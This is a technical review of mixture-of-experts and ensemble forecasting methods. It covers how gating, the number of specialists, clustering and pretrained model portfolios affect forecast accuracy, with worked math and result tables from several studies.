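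EliMoE had the lowest scaled error of 11 forecasters on weekly electricity demand (0.76) and daily river flow (1.40), and tied for the lowest on sales of car parts. On monthly tourism its error was 1.49, against 1.44 for the best model. It did much worse on the hourly M4 series, with 1.47 against 0.77 for MoGU, another mixture of experts. Training and forecasting took EliMoE about 3 seconds on the weekly electricity data, compared with 277 seconds for a transformer.

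To test the mechanism, El Mahtout and Ziel started one expert with a very small gate weight. Its training signal stayed close to zero with the ordinary loss but was much larger with the added loss, and the expert's own forecasts improved. This is good evidence that the added loss helps experts learn even when the gate gives them little weight.

The evidence that rescued experts improve the combined forecast is weaker. The table gives mean absolute errors for river flow, averaged over ten training runs. The column for $\gamma = 1$ shows the ordinary mixture.

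| Data for the individual losses | γ = 0 | γ = 0.25 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.75 | γ = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nested recent periods | 9.40 | 8.42 | 7.61 | 8.05 | 7.98 |
| Separate periods | 10.09 | 8.05 | 8.12 | 7.59 | 7.98 |
| Whole record for every expert | 7.77 | 7.96 | 8.48 | 8.44 | 7.98 |

The best settings reduced the error by about 5%, but only three of the nine settings that combined the two losses beat the ordinary mixture. All the figures come from the last 30 days of one river's record, and repeating the training doesn't add test data.

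With $\gamma = 0$ and the whole record, the gate gets no training because it affects only the combined loss. The forecast is then an average of separately trained models with essentially arbitrary weights. Its error of 7.77 was lower than the ordinary mixture's, but its root-mean-square error was slightly higher. On this small test, joint training had no clear advantage over averaging.

Adding the individual losses to two other mixtures, MoLE and MoGU, improved both on the same river data for every setting except $\gamma = 0.25$. The largest reduction in mean absolute error was about 25%, for MoGU.

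### More experts and worse forecasts

In *More Experts, Worse Dynamics*, Pandey (2026) tested specialization by forecasting the next value in artificial sequences with three known regimes: 500 steps of chaos, 500 of stable oscillation and 300 of a noisy autoregressive process. Each expert was a linear state-space model, which keeps a hidden state of 64 numbers and updates it at every step with a transition operator. The gate used the current value and the size of the hidden state to average the experts' operators, and the model forecast with the averaged operator.

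Pandey compared models with one, two, four and eight experts. Each expert added parameters, so the models with more experts had more capacity. Two experts occasionally did slightly better than one, but four and eight had higher average errors and varied much more between training runs. With four experts, the mean squared error, scaled by the variance of the data, averaged 0.0283 over five runs, compared with 0.0258 for one expert.

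That difference is far from conclusive ($p = 0.53$). The model with one expert had lower error in three of the five runs, but in the other two, the model with four experts had errors 21% and 28% lower. The four-expert model's instability is clearer than its loss of average accuracy, since its standard deviation between runs was ten times as large.

The gate collapsed, sending most steps in all three regimes to the same expert, even though Pandey began by training it on the true regime labels and phased them out over 15 passes through the data. Pandey also added penalties for using the experts unevenly and for experts being too similar. The gate used soft weights, so giving every expert some weight does not prevent collapse.

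Pandey then kept the correct labels throughout training. The gate now used two different experts, but the overall error was 0.0229, still higher than the 0.0200 with one.

| Regime | One expert | Four experts, correct labels | Change in error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chaos | 0.0077 | 0.0027 | −65% |
| Oscillation | 0.0107 | 0.0176 | +65% |
| Noise | 0.0563 | 0.0658 | +17% |

Pandey concludes that poor routing wasn't the root cause, which is slightly too strong because two experts cannot fully specialize in three regimes, even with correct labels. Pandey also froze the experts at their starting values and trained only the gate, which raised the error to 0.986, about as bad as always forecasting the mean. Rajabi and Salehi froze their experts after the experts had learned their regimes, so Pandey's result shows only that a gate cannot make up for untrained experts.

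Even the improvement in the chaotic regime may be misleading. In the main experiment, four experts cut the squared error there by 61%, but their forecasts were too smooth and lost much of the fine structure of the chaotic motion. The lower error is still an improvement for someone who needs only the next value, but it may not be for someone who wants to simulate the system.

### Why averaged operators damp oscillations

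Pandey's explanation is that averaging operators weakens oscillations. In a linear model, a complex number $\lambda = re^{i\theta}$ describes each oscillation. At every step the oscillation turns by the angle $\theta$, and its size is multiplied by $r$, which is below 1 in a stable model. If two experts have the same $r$ but different angles, the averaged operator has

$$|\alpha re^{i\theta_1} + (1-\alpha)re^{i\theta_2}| < r$$

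for any weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The two numbers are arrows of equal length that point in different directions, so their average is a shorter arrow. The averaged model therefore loses its oscillation faster than either expert would.

With $r = 0.99$, equal weights and angles 60 degrees apart, the averaged number has magnitude 0.857. After 18 steps, each expert's oscillation is still at 83% of its original size, but the averaged model's is at 6%.

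Averaging forecasts works differently, because each expert keeps its own operator and hidden state. The two oscillations drift out of phase and partly cancel, but they line up again every six steps. At step 18, their average is also 83% of the original size.

The same difference appears in the series with multipliers of 0.8 and −0.8. Averaging the multipliers gives zero, so the two-step-ahead forecast is zero. But if the current regime persists, both experts forecast $0.64\,y_t$ two steps ahead, so their average is the same. Averaging forecasts can also flatten them, as it does one step ahead, but if the regime probabilities are correct, the flattening reflects real uncertainty about the regime.

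In a direct comparison with the same experts and gate design, averaging forecasts gave an error of 0.0705, against 0.0839 for averaging operators. Both were worse than a single expert, so damping cannot be the whole explanation. Damping also can't explain the failure with correct labels if the gate put nearly all its weight on one expert at each step, because there would be almost nothing to average.

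## How many specialists, and why returns diminish

Pandey's models forecast worse on average with four or eight experts than with one, whereas a 2026 mixture of linear models was still improving at 200 experts. An ensemble can grow by averaging more forecasts of the same quantity or by dividing the data among more specialists. Averaging more forecasts mainly adds computing time, but adding specialists also leaves less data for each one, so there can be too many specialists even when computing time is not a constraint.

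### Averaging more forecasts

Suppose $M$ unbiased forecasts have the same error variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $r$. The error variance of their average is then

$$s^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{M}\right)$$

With $r = 0.8$, averaging two forecasts lowers the error from $s^2$ to $0.90\,s^2$. Averaging four lowers it to $0.85\,s^2$ and eight to $0.825\,s^2$, but no number of forecasts lowers it below $0.80\,s^2$. Whatever the correlation, two forecasts achieve half of the possible gain, four three quarters, and eight seven eighths.

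Correlations this high are normal, because all the models miss the same random shocks. If unpredictable noise makes up 80% of each forecast's error variance and the models' own mistakes are unrelated, the correlation is 0.8. Models trained on the same data usually share some mistakes too, which raises the limit further.

The formula assumes that all the forecasts are equally accurate. Averaging a forecast with an error variance of 1 and one with a variance of 4 gives an error variance of 1.25, even if their errors are uncorrelated. Adding a weak member can therefore make an equal-weight average worse.

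### Dividing the data more finely

Now suppose demand at many substations rises with temperature, with slopes spread evenly between 0 and 2. Temperature and noise both have a variance of 1, and the utility has 1,000 observations in all. It divides the range of slopes into $K$ equal parts, fits one specialist to each part, and assigns every substation to the correct specialist.

Each specialist covers slopes over a range of $2/K$. Evenly spread values have a variance of one twelfth of their range squared, so the differences that remain within a group add $1/(3K^2)$ to the squared error. Each specialist also has only $1000/K$ observations, so estimation error adds about $K/1000$. The total excess error is approximately

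$$\frac{1}{3K^2}+\frac{K}{1000}$$

| Specialists | Differences within groups | Estimation error | Total, perfect gate | Total, imperfect gate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.001 | 0.334 | 0.334 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.002 | 0.085 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.025 | 0.055 |
| 8 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.048 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.053 |

Each doubling of the number of specialists removes three quarters of the remaining error caused by differences within groups. The first split therefore reduces this error by 0.25, while going from eight specialists to 16 reduces it by only 0.004. Each doubling also doubles estimation error, which rises by 0.008 between eight and 16 specialists, so total error increases. The same tradeoff sets the transition point between pooling and separate fitting.

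With a perfect gate, the best number of specialists is nine. For $n$ observations, the best number is close to $(2n/3)^{1/3}$, so a utility needs eight times as much data to justify twice as many specialists. If each specialist had 24 weights and only one of those weights differed between substations, the best number would drop to three.

### How gate errors change the best number

In the last column of the table, the specialists are the same, but the gate has to estimate each substation's slope when it forecasts. Its estimate is 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low, with equal probability, so it picks the wrong specialist for 10% of substations when there are two specialists, 30% when there are four and 70% when there are eight.

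The imperfect gate's mistakes add less error than their frequency suggests, because it only ever confuses neighbouring specialists, and does so when the substation's slope is close to the boundary between them. With $K$ specialists, for $K$ up to ten, the mistakes add $0.04\,(1-1/K)$ to the squared error. This added error grows with $K$, so the best number of specialists falls from nine to seven. Later splits also help less than they would with a perfect gate. Going from four specialists to eight reduces the error by 0.012 with the perfect gate but by only 0.007 with the imperfect one.

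Gating mistakes reduce accuracy more when the specialists have no natural order, because a gate that confuses, say, a holiday with a working day doesn't pick a near neighbour with a similar forecast.

### What theory proves about mixtures of experts

A mixture of linear experts can approximate any continuous function of bounded inputs if it has enough experts, as *An Introduction to the Practical and Theoretical Aspects of Mixture-of-Experts Modeling* (2017) explains. How many it needs depends on how smooth the function is and how many inputs it has. Zeevi, Meir and Maiorov (1998), in *Error bounds for functional approximation and estimation using mixtures of experts*, derived a rate for functions with $r$ derivatives and $d$ inputs. Zeevi, Meir and Adler, in *Time Series Prediction Using Mixtures of Experts*, applied it to forecasting from the last $d$ values of a series. For $K$ experts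 and a large number $N$ of observations, their bound on the excess squared error is approximately

$$\frac{c}{K^{2r/d}}+\frac{m_K}{2N}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $m_K$ is the effective number of parameters. The bound has the same shape as the substation example. More experts shrink the first term and increase the second.

The forecasting result assumes that the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical properties don't change over time, which rules out a permanent break. It also assumes that dependence on the distant past fades exponentially. Finally, the best forecast must be a smooth function of the window, which rules out a threshold model whose forecast jumps at the threshold.

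Jiang and Tanner (2013), in *Hierarchical Mixtures-of-Experts for Exponential Family Regression Models with Generalized Linear Mean Functions*, studied mixtures whose gate makes a series of decisions, like a tree. For functions with two continuous derivatives and $s$ inputs, their upper bound on the squared error when data are plentiful is proportional to $K^{-4/s}$, where $K$ is the number of specialists. They assume independent observations and a gate that can divide the inputs into arbitrarily small regions, as the usual logistic gates can.

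Adding experts reduces the approximation bound less as the number of inputs grows. If the function being approximated has two derivatives, doubling the number of experts divides the bound by 16 with one input and by 2 with four. With 24 inputs, such as a day of hourly readings, doubling cuts the bound by only 11%, and halving it would take 64 times as many experts. These are upper limits on the error, so a particular series may need far fewer experts.

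The rates also do not favour specialists over a global model. Zeevi, Meir and Adler point out that a single neural network has the same rate, with its hidden units in place of the experts. The theorems also assume that the gate and the experts receive the same inputs, so they provide no evidence about closing a specialization gap.

Mendes and Jiang (2011), in *Convergence Rates for Mixture-of-Experts*, studied how the number of experts should grow with the sample size $n$. For independent observations and a function of $s$ inputs with $\alpha$ derivatives, they found that the error falls at the best possible rate if the number of experts grows as $n^{s/(2\alpha+s)}$. With one input and one derivative, this is the cube root of $n$, as in the substation example.

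They also compared many simple experts with a few complex ones. Their experts are polynomials, and raising the degree speeds up the approximation only until the degree reaches $\alpha-1$, after which it just adds parameters. With four inputs, a linear expert has five coefficients, a quadratic one 15 and a cubic one 35, so complex experts make sense only when the function is smooth enough for the higher degree to help.

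### Two, four and six experts with equal capacity

In *Regime-Gated Residual Mixture-of-Experts for Cross-Sectional Volatility Forecasting*, Ye and Borde (2026) varied the number of experts, narrowing each one as the number grew to keep overall capacity about the same. They forecast the volatility of 1,027 US stocks over the next five days, in 30 successive test quarters from April 2018 to October 2025. A base network learns to make the main forecast and is then frozen, while the experts learn corrections to it. A gate weights the corrections using the stock's features, market volatility and stock-specific volatility.

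Ye and Borde's main measure is the information coefficient, which is the daily rank correlation between predicted and realised volatility across stocks, averaged over all test days. A value of 1 would mean that the model ranked the stocks perfectly every day. They trained each version 30 times and counted a run as collapsed if its average loss on a standard volatility measure exceeded 2, compared with about 0.7 for the main model.

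| Model | Information coefficient | Collapsed runs out of 30 |
|---|---:|---:|
| One network of similar capacity | 0.5421 | 3 |
| Two correction experts | 0.5466 | 0 |
| Four correction experts | 0.5469 | 0 |
| Six correction experts | 0.5467 | 3 |
| Four experts, last layer started at random | 0.5430 | 13 |
| Four ordinary experts, no base network | 0.5413 | 24 |

Using two experts instead of four worsened the result by only 0.0004 before rounding, about a third of the variation between training runs. Six experts brought no improvement and made training less stable. The design of the experts mattered much more than their number. In the main model, the corrections start at zero, so training begins from the base forecast. With random starting values, nearly half of the runs collapsed. Without the base network, four experts did slightly worse than one large network.

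Regime information explains very little of the gain, since removing both volatility measures from the gate lowered the coefficient by less than 0.001. The gate's largest weight was usually close to 0.25, the equal weight for four experts. The model therefore behaves more like an average of corrections than a set of distinct specialists, and adding a fifth or sixth similar expert to an average helps little. Blending the experts with soft weights still worked better than hard selection of a single expert, which lowered the coefficient by 0.002–0.003.

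The experts may have been more useful in turbulent markets. The four-expert model's advantage over the single network was 0.005 across all days but 0.021 on the 10% of days with the highest market volatility. Ye and Borde didn't report whether more experts helped on those days, so there might be a benefit that the overall averages don't show.

### Up to 200 linear models

*REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) tested a much wider range. It trains a neural network, groups inputs that activate similar sets of hidden units, and fits a linear model to each group. The data are tables and images instead of time series. Even the hourly bike rentals were split at random, so the model could learn from hours later than those in the test. The experiments therefore show how the number of regimes affects fit, but they don't test forecasting.

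Cheng and colleagues tried 5, 10, 50, 100, 150 and 200 regimes, plus one extra setting on two data sets. The results fell into several patterns:

- For bike rentals, the error was lowest with 10 regimes, at 134.7 rentals an hour, and rose with more.
- For Californian house prices and forest types, accuracy kept improving up to 200 regimes, although prices gained little after 150.
- For small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, accuracy fell steadily, and faster beyond 50 regimes.
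- For handwritten digits, accuracy stayed nearly perfect throughout.

The amount of data explains part of this. The forest-type data had 371,847 training cases and the bike-rental data only 11,122. But the house-price data had just 13,209 and still benefited from 150 regimes. The linear models for house prices have only eight inputs, compared with 19 for bike rentals, and the relation between location and price may need a finer division into regimes.

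REALM also reduces the usual disadvantage of small groups. If a regime in tabular data has too few cases, it adds artificial ones and uses the original neural network to label them. With 150 regimes, the housing data provide only 88 real cases per regime on average, below the minimum of 100. Many of those specialists were therefore trained partly on the network's labels, and the performance of specialists fitted only to real data might have peaked with fewer regimes.

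Even with the best number of specialists, the linear models were less accurate than one flexible model. The original network had an error of 89.5 on bike rentals, a third lower than REALM's error with 10 regimes. REALM is meant to make predictions easier to explain, which may justify the higher error, but a forecaster who cares only about accuracy would keep the single network.

### Which members an ensemble can lose

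Another way to find the right size is to remove members from a finished ensemble. *Horizon-specific expert fusion for photovoltaic power forecasting* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines eight forecasts of a Californian solar farm's output up to four hours ahead. Three come from neural networks, three from searches for similar past days, one from a typical daily curve and one from the boosted-tree model LightGBM. The weights vary with the horizon but not with the weather, so the system averages different models without a regime gate.

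The ensemble's mean absolute error was 4.32% of the farm's capacity, compared with 4.50% for its best model, LightGBM, alone. With equal weights, the weak members would have raised the ensemble's error to 5.23%. Xu and colleagues then removed each model in turn and refitted the other weights. Removing LightGBM raised the error by 0.139 percentage points, and removing the neural networks TimeMixer and N-HiTS raised it by 0.064 and 0.038. Removing the typical daily curve or one of the searches left the error unchanged, and removing either of the other two searches lowered it very slightly.

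After adjustment for the eight comparisons, only the loss from removing N-HiTS was statistically significant. Removing LightGBM had a larger effect, but that effect varied more over time. Removing one model at a time can understate the value of similar models, since each can replace the other. The results therefore don't prove that all three searches could be removed together, though a smaller ensemble is worth testing.

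On a second solar data set, the eight models together had an error of 2.141%, compared with 2.143% for LightGBM alone, so adding the other seven models barely reduced the error.

### What extra members cost

Zanotti (2025), in *The cost of ensembling*, measured accuracy and computing time on two large retail data sets, M5 and VN1. The table shows results for simple averages of the forecasts from the most accurate global models. The error is the root mean squared error relative to that of a rule that repeats past sales.

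| Models averaged | M5 error | M5 computing time | VN1 error | VN1 computing time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.755 | 4.3 hours | 1.543 | 16 minutes |
| 2 | 0.757 | 16.6 hours | 1.472 | 37 minutes |
| 3 | 0.757 | 19.8 hours | 1.517 | 58 minutes |
| 4 | 0.758 | 25.7 hours | 1.524 | 7.9 hours |
| 5 | 0.763 | 30.6 hours | 1.544 | 8.0 hours |

On VN1, averaging two models reduced the error by 4.6%, but averaging five removed the whole gain. Each added model was less accurate than those before it, so the average got worse instead of levelling off. On M5, no average beat the best single model on point forecasts. For forecast distributions, an average of the four fastest models had a 15% lower loss than the best single one. Zanotti's conclusion that ensembles consistently improve forecasts is therefore true on M5 only for distributions.

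Averages of the fastest models kept improving as they grew, but a steep improvement can simply mean that the ensemble started with a bad model. On VN1, the two fastest models were linear regression and XGBoost, and linear regression was very inaccurate. Raising the number of models from two to five diluted its influence and lowered the error from 5.72 to 3.67, which was still more than twice the error of the best single model.

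Retraining less often saved time with less loss of accuracy than dropping a useful model. On M5, retraining every two weeks instead of every week cut computing time by about a third and hardly changed the accuracy of the point forecasts.

### Choosing the number by validation

A forecaster can choose $K$ by fitting the specialists and the gate for each candidate number on early data, then comparing their forecasts over a later validation period. In that period, the gate must choose specialists without access to the true regimes. Otherwise the comparison would leave out the error from its wrong choices and favour too many specialists. The forecaster then tests the chosen $K$ on a third, still later period, because its validation error is low partly by luck.

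The comparison should include a single global model, since the best number of specialists may be one. It should also include, for each number of specialists, the same number of models fitted to random parts of the data. If those models forecast as well as the specialists, the gain comes from averaging or extra parameters, as it did for the randomly grouped M4 series.

Testing 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 specialists is usually fine enough because the error changes little near its minimum. In the substation example, the total squared error, including the noise, is 1.025 with four specialists and 1.013 with nine. Detecting that difference reliably would take a few thousand independent validation forecasts, more than the 1,000 observations available for training. Repeating the comparison over several periods and training runs helps show how much of a difference is due to chance.

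A common rule is to choose the smallest number of specialists whose validation error is within one standard error of the lowest. Ye and Borde used a stricter rule for their model's settings. The best setting had to beat the second best by more than the variation between training runs, and it couldn't be at the edge of the tested range. A best result at the edge, such as REALM's 200 regimes for forest types, doesn't show where the optimum is.

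Validation works poorly for rare regimes. A validation year contains one Labour Day, so it cannot show whether Labour Day needs its own specialist. The modeller has to validate on several years of data or rely on knowledge of the holiday.

A forecaster with too little data to set aside a validation period can instead add a penalty for complexity to the training error. Zeevi, Meir and Maiorov propose a penalty based on the effective number of parameters, but they warn that the argument for it assumes a large sample, which such a forecaster doesn't have.

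### Why the elbow rule can mislead

The elbow rule is a popular shortcut in which forecasters plot the error, or the spread within clusters, against the number of groups and pick the point where the curve bends. They often apply it to the same data they used to form the groups, where more groups almost always fit better and the curve has no minimum.

In the substation example, the differences within groups contribute $1/(3K^2)$. Doubling the number of groups always divides this by four, so the curve has no special point, and where it appears to bend depends on the range plotted. It seems to bend at two or three groups when plotted from 1 to 16, and at around ten when plotted from 4 to 64.

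The best number of specialists rises with the amount of data, from four with 125 observations to nine with 1,000 and 87 with a million, although the curve itself stays the same. An analyst who always stopped at the bend in the curve would therefore use too few specialists with a large data set.

The rule is more reliable when the data contain a few clearly distinct regimes. With four equally common regimes and a good method of finding them, the error drops until there are four groups and then flattens. But if the groups come from clustering on features, a sharp elbow only shows how many kinds of series differ in those features, which may not match the number of specialists needed.

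## Controlled comparisons on collections of series and pretrained forecasters

Two matched controls help show how much of an ensemble's gain comes from specialization. One fits the same number of models to random groups of series, and the other averages copies of one global model trained from different random starting points.

### Clusters, random groups and reseeded networks

Godahewa and colleagues ran both controls on eight public data sets, ranging in size from the 72 series of the CIF 2016 competition to the 48,000 monthly series of the M4 competition. They tested recurrent networks, feed-forward networks and pooled linear regression as global models.

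Their main method divides the series into two groups, then into three, and so on up to seven, and fits one model per group each time. This produces 27 models and six forecasts for each series, which the method averages. The result therefore doesn't depend on a single division, and a series that lands in an unsuitable group in one division may land in a better one in another.

The table gives symmetric percentage errors for the recurrent networks. The last column comes from a version that groups series with similar shapes, even if those shapes are stretched or compressed in time. The random groups follow the same scheme of two to seven groups, and the reseeded ensemble averages five networks, each trained on all the series.

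| Data | One global network | Reseeded networks | Random groups | Clustered groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| M4, monthly | 14.21 | 14.39 | 14.04 | 13.48 |
| M3, monthly | 14.82 | 14.74 | 14.64 | 14.14 |
| Household electricity, half-hourly | 34.96 | 34.94 | 35.28 | 34.79 |
| Household electricity, monthly | 26.76 | 26.72 | 25.69 | 25.64 |
| Hospital | 19.80 | 19.76 | 19.41 | 19.40 |
| CIF 2016 | 11.47 | 10.98 | 10.81 | 11.10 |
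| Tourism | 15.99 | 16.21 | 16.49 | 16.46 |
| Web traffic | 46.52 | 46.42 | 47.03 | 46.99 |

On M4, clustering lowered the error by 0.73 points and random grouping by 0.17, so about three quarters of the gain depended on which series were grouped together. Reseeding made the forecasts slightly worse, so averaging similar networks explains none of the gain. The M3 results were much the same.

On the monthly electricity data, clustering beat the single network by 1.12 points, but random groups beat it by 1.07, so without that control the comparison would have overstated the benefit of specialists. Random groups also did as well as clusters on the hospital data. On CIF 2016, random groups and even reseeding beat shape-based clustering.

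No way of grouping the series helped the recurrent networks on tourism or web traffic. Godahewa and colleagues attribute the web result to homogeneity, since most pages in that data set have similar traffic patterns. But their results for linear models don't fit this explanation. On the same web data, clustering by features cut the error of pooled regression from 131.9 to 91.5, while random groups cut it only to 128.6. On tourism, the error was 15.86 for pooled regression, 15.16 with feature clusters and 15.79 with random groups. The series evidently differed in ways that a single linear equation missed. On web traffic, a single recurrent network was far more accurate than any of the linear models, so it had probably captured those differences without separate specialists.

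Pooled regression also provides the cleanest test on M4, because least squares has no random starting values. The error was 13.77 with one equation for all the series, 13.73 with random groups and 12.87 with groups clustered by shape, so nearly all of the gain depended on grouping the series by shape.

The tuning may have favoured the specialists. To save time, the researchers tuned each network's settings on a random sample about the size of a small group, then used the same settings for the global network. The global network had several times as much data, so it could probably have benefited from a larger design.

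Averaging forecasts from different kinds of model provided much of the benefit of clustering. When Godahewa and colleagues averaged the single recurrent network's M4 forecasts with those of exponential smoothing and ARIMA, both fitted to each series separately, the error fell from 14.21 to 12.73. Using the clustered ensemble in place of the single network reduced it only slightly further, to 12.57. Clustering's advantage shrank from 0.73 points to 0.16, presumably because the local models already adapted the forecast to each series. On tourism, the combination with the single network was the most accurate method in the study, with an error of 14.26. On web traffic, however, adding the local models made the networks' forecasts worse.

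### The winners of the M4 and M5 competitions

Forecasting competitions use far more series than most experiments, but the entries differ in many ways at once. As Godahewa and colleagues describe it, Smyl's winning M4 entry combined a recurrent network shared by many series, exponential-smoothing parameters for each series, and the ensemble of specialists that compete for training data. The entry had global, local and specialist components, so its win doesn't show how much each contributed.

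Godahewa and colleagues tested a generic version of the competing specialists, without Smyl's other components. On monthly M4 data, the version with recurrent networks had an error of 13.96, better than one global network but worse than the ensemble clustered by shape. They caution that the method may need more careful preprocessing and tuning than they gave it.

The runner-up in M4 was a learned gate that used boosted decision trees and 42 features of each series to weight forecasts from several local models. The third-placed entry also combined statistical models.

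A boosted-tree model trained across many series won the M5 retail competition. Godahewa and colleagues write that global models had won all the recent forecasting contests on Kaggle. They call any model trained across many series "global", even if it doesn't cover the whole collection. These wins are good evidence for pooling over fitting each series alone, but they are little help in judging whether one model for the whole collection beats one model per group.

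### One parameter budget, several allocations

Khoury and colleagues control capacity more tightly in their correction experiments, because the main corrections to each of their three frozen forecasters have the same parameter budget. The forecasters are DLinear, a linear model; PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts each series from its own past; and iTransformer, which also uses the other series. The shared correction is a single rank-64 matrix, while the specialists are four rank-16 matrices, with two active at a time.

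The table gives the percentage by which each correction reduced the frozen forecaster's mean squared error, averaged over eleven data sets and horizons of 96 and 720 steps. The last row is a reference with a larger budget, up to about 220 times larger for the data set with the most series.

| Correction | DLinear | PatchTST | iTransformer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One shared correction | 0.96 | 5.79 | 0.60 |
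| Random pair of experts for each series | 0.85 | 6.27 | 1.18 |
| Experts for series with similar forecasting rules | 2.32 | 7.95 | 2.24 |
| Learned mixture for each series | 3.57 | 12.41 | 7.62 |
| Gate that uses the current window | 10.46 | 6.46 | 0.49 |
| Gate that uses series identity and the window | 11.49 | 10.36 | 7.20 |
| Separate correction for each series | 4.23 | 17.60 | 13.83 |

The learned mixtures had lower error than the shared correction, by 2.48% on DLinear, 7.41% on PatchTST and 7.07% on iTransformer. They also had lower error than random pairs, by 2.74%, 6.96% and 6.53%, and were more accurate on at least nine of the eleven data sets with every forecaster.

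The learned mixtures can adjust the weights as well as choose the experts, whereas random pairs use equal weights. Grouping by similar rules also uses equal weights, so comparing it with random pairs isolates the effect of choosing the experts. That choice reduced the error by only 1.1–1.9%, so much of the learned mixtures' benefit came from fitting the weights to each series.

On the two transformers, a separate correction for each series did even better. Four specialists evidently didn't capture all the differences between series, and these data sets have enough observations per series to support finer divisions.

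Freezing the forecasters might have exaggerated the benefit, because the specialists could have been correcting errors that further training would have removed. Khoury and colleagues therefore also trained the forecasters and the learned mixtures together. These jointly trained models had 4.3%, 9.8% and 7.6% lower error than forecasters that received the extra training without a correction, so the gain did not depend on freezing.

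### Traffic sensors and the length of the window

Most of the average gain came from four collections of five-minute traffic-flow readings. On those, the learned mixtures beat the shared correction by an average of 18% with PatchTST and 17% with iTransformer. On the other seven data sets, the average gains were only 1.3% and 1.5%.

The divide may well come from how much time the window covers. A window of 96 steps spans eight hours of five-minute readings but four days of hourly ones. Two sensors may be indistinguishable over eight hours on a weekday morning but easy to tell apart over four days. Road traffic itself can't explain the divide, because one of the other seven data sets also covers it, with hourly road occupancy from 862 sensors, and the gain there was 0.3% or less with both transformers.

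Khoury and colleagues tested a longer window on PEMS04, one of the traffic-flow collections. They trained iTransformer to forecast 96 steps from the previous 720, which cover two and a half days.

| Window | No correction | Shared correction | Learned mixture for each series |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 96 steps | 0.304 | 0.301 | 0.233 |
| 720 steps | 0.109 | 0.108 | 0.104 |

The learned mixtures reduced the error by 23% with the short window but by only 5% with the long one. The global model with a long window had less than half the error of the specialists with a short one. The model with the longer window had about 319,000 more parameters and slightly fewer training cases, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the extra history. Even so, if a longer record is available, extending the window is worth trying before adding specialists.

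### Why the linear forecaster preferred a window-based gate

A gate that used only the current window barely improved iTransformer, but it improved DLinear almost three times as much as the learned mixtures did. This is because the gate makes DLinear's forecast nonlinear, while the two transformers were nonlinear already. DLinear's forecast is a weighted sum of past values. A correction with fixed proportions for each series is another weighted sum, so the corrected forecast is still linear. If the proportions depend on the window, the correction multiplies past values by a function of past values, so the forecast is no longer linear.

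Two further controls support this account. In the first, the researchers trained a gate that received the series identity and an unrelated window from the same series. On DLinear, this gate gained 3.46%, about the same as mixtures that ignored the window (3.57%) and well below the gate with the correct window (11.49%). On the transformers, the gate with the correct window did only about 0.7% better than the one with the unrelated window.

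The second control kept a single shared correction but let its strength vary with the series and the window. This also made the forecast nonlinear, but the gain on DLinear was only 4.2%. The gate was therefore useful mainly because it could switch among several linear rules, as a threshold model does. A more flexible global model did not always beat the gated DLinear. With the shared correction, PatchTST had an average error of 0.401, compared with 0.386 for DLinear with its best gate. iTransformer with the shared correction had a lower error, 0.332, but it also used calendar features and the other series' histories.

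Extra information also helped one rival method, MoLE, a mixture of linear models whose gate uses the calendar. MoLE reduced DLinear's error by 10.4% in its original form, but by only 1.7% when restricted to the same expert budget and input information as the other methods. Separate tests that held capacity fixed confirmed that the calendar accounted for a substantial part of the original gain.

### Selecting among pretrained specialists

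Specialists can also compete with much larger global models that forecast new data without being trained on it. Kayaalp, Türkmen and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Efficient Pretrained Model Portfolios for Time Series Forecasting*, built a set of small pretrained forecasters called Chroma. They trained a generalist for 200,000 steps on a large, varied collection of series, then trained copies of it for another 1,000 steps, each on one part of the data.

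One set of specialists divides the data into five groups by sampling frequency, from several readings an hour to monthly or slower. Another divides the data into six subject domains, such as energy, transport and retail. Each set also includes the generalist.

For each new data set, every model forecasts the last part of the known history. Chroma then uses either the model with the lowest error on that part or a weighted ensemble. The control is a similarly sized set of generalist models trained on the same data with different random starting values. It goes through the same selection.

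The table shows each model's quantile loss on 27 data sets that none of the models saw in training, relative to the loss of a generalist with one million parameters. Quantile loss penalises forecast distributions whose quantiles are far from the outcomes.

| Available models | One selected, 4 million parameters | Weighted ensemble, 4 million | One selected, 9 million | Weighted ensemble, 9 million |
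|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single generalist | 0.960 | | 0.958 | |
| Several generalists | 0.942 | 0.939 | 0.944 | 0.919 |
| Domain specialists | 0.939 | 0.932 | 0.923 | 0.915 |
| Frequency specialists | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.909 | 0.896 |

At four million parameters, selecting a frequency specialist lowered the loss from 0.960 to 0.880. Selecting among generalists lowered it to 0.942, less than a quarter of that gain. Averaging can't explain the rest, because the selected forecast comes from a single model. Nor can the size of the individual models, because they all have the same number of parameters.

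The result depended mostly on the choice of groups. With the smaller models, selected domain specialists were barely better than selected generalists. A plausible reason is that domains mix sampling frequencies, which determine how many steps a cycle takes. A daily cycle takes 24 steps in hourly data and 288 in five-minute data, and the energy specialist was trained on series sampled at intervals from four seconds to a week. But the benchmark consists mainly of infrequently sampled series, so specialists for such data may have had unusually many chances to help.

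Specialists' advantage over generalists also seems to shrink in larger models. Selected frequency specialists had a 7% lower loss than selected generalists at one million parameters and a 4% lower loss at nine million, although the gap narrowed unevenly. A larger generalist has more capacity to learn a different rule for each frequency. Chroma performed comparably to several larger pretrained forecasters with 200–500 million parameters, but Kayaalp and colleagues didn't train specialists of that size.

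### Bias, variance and the failure of simple averaging

To explain why several generalists helped so little, Kayaalp and colleagues trained ten generalist models at each size with different random starting values and tested them on 10,000 artificial series without noise, so that every error came from the models. They then split the squared error into variance, which is the spread of the ten forecasts around their average, and bias, which is the squared distance between that average and the truth. Averaging many models of the same kind removes the variance but leaves the bias unchanged.

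The last column below gives the actual benefit of a weighted ensemble of generalists on the 27 real data sets.

| Parameters | Bias part | Variance | Variance as share of total | Ensemble's gain on real data |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 million | 65.3 | 10.1 | 13% | 1.3% |
| 2 million | 49.0 | 12.3 | 20% | 2.7% |
| 4 million | 22.0 | 6.4 | 23% | 2.2% |
| 9 million | 20.1 | 8.4 | 29% | 4.1% |

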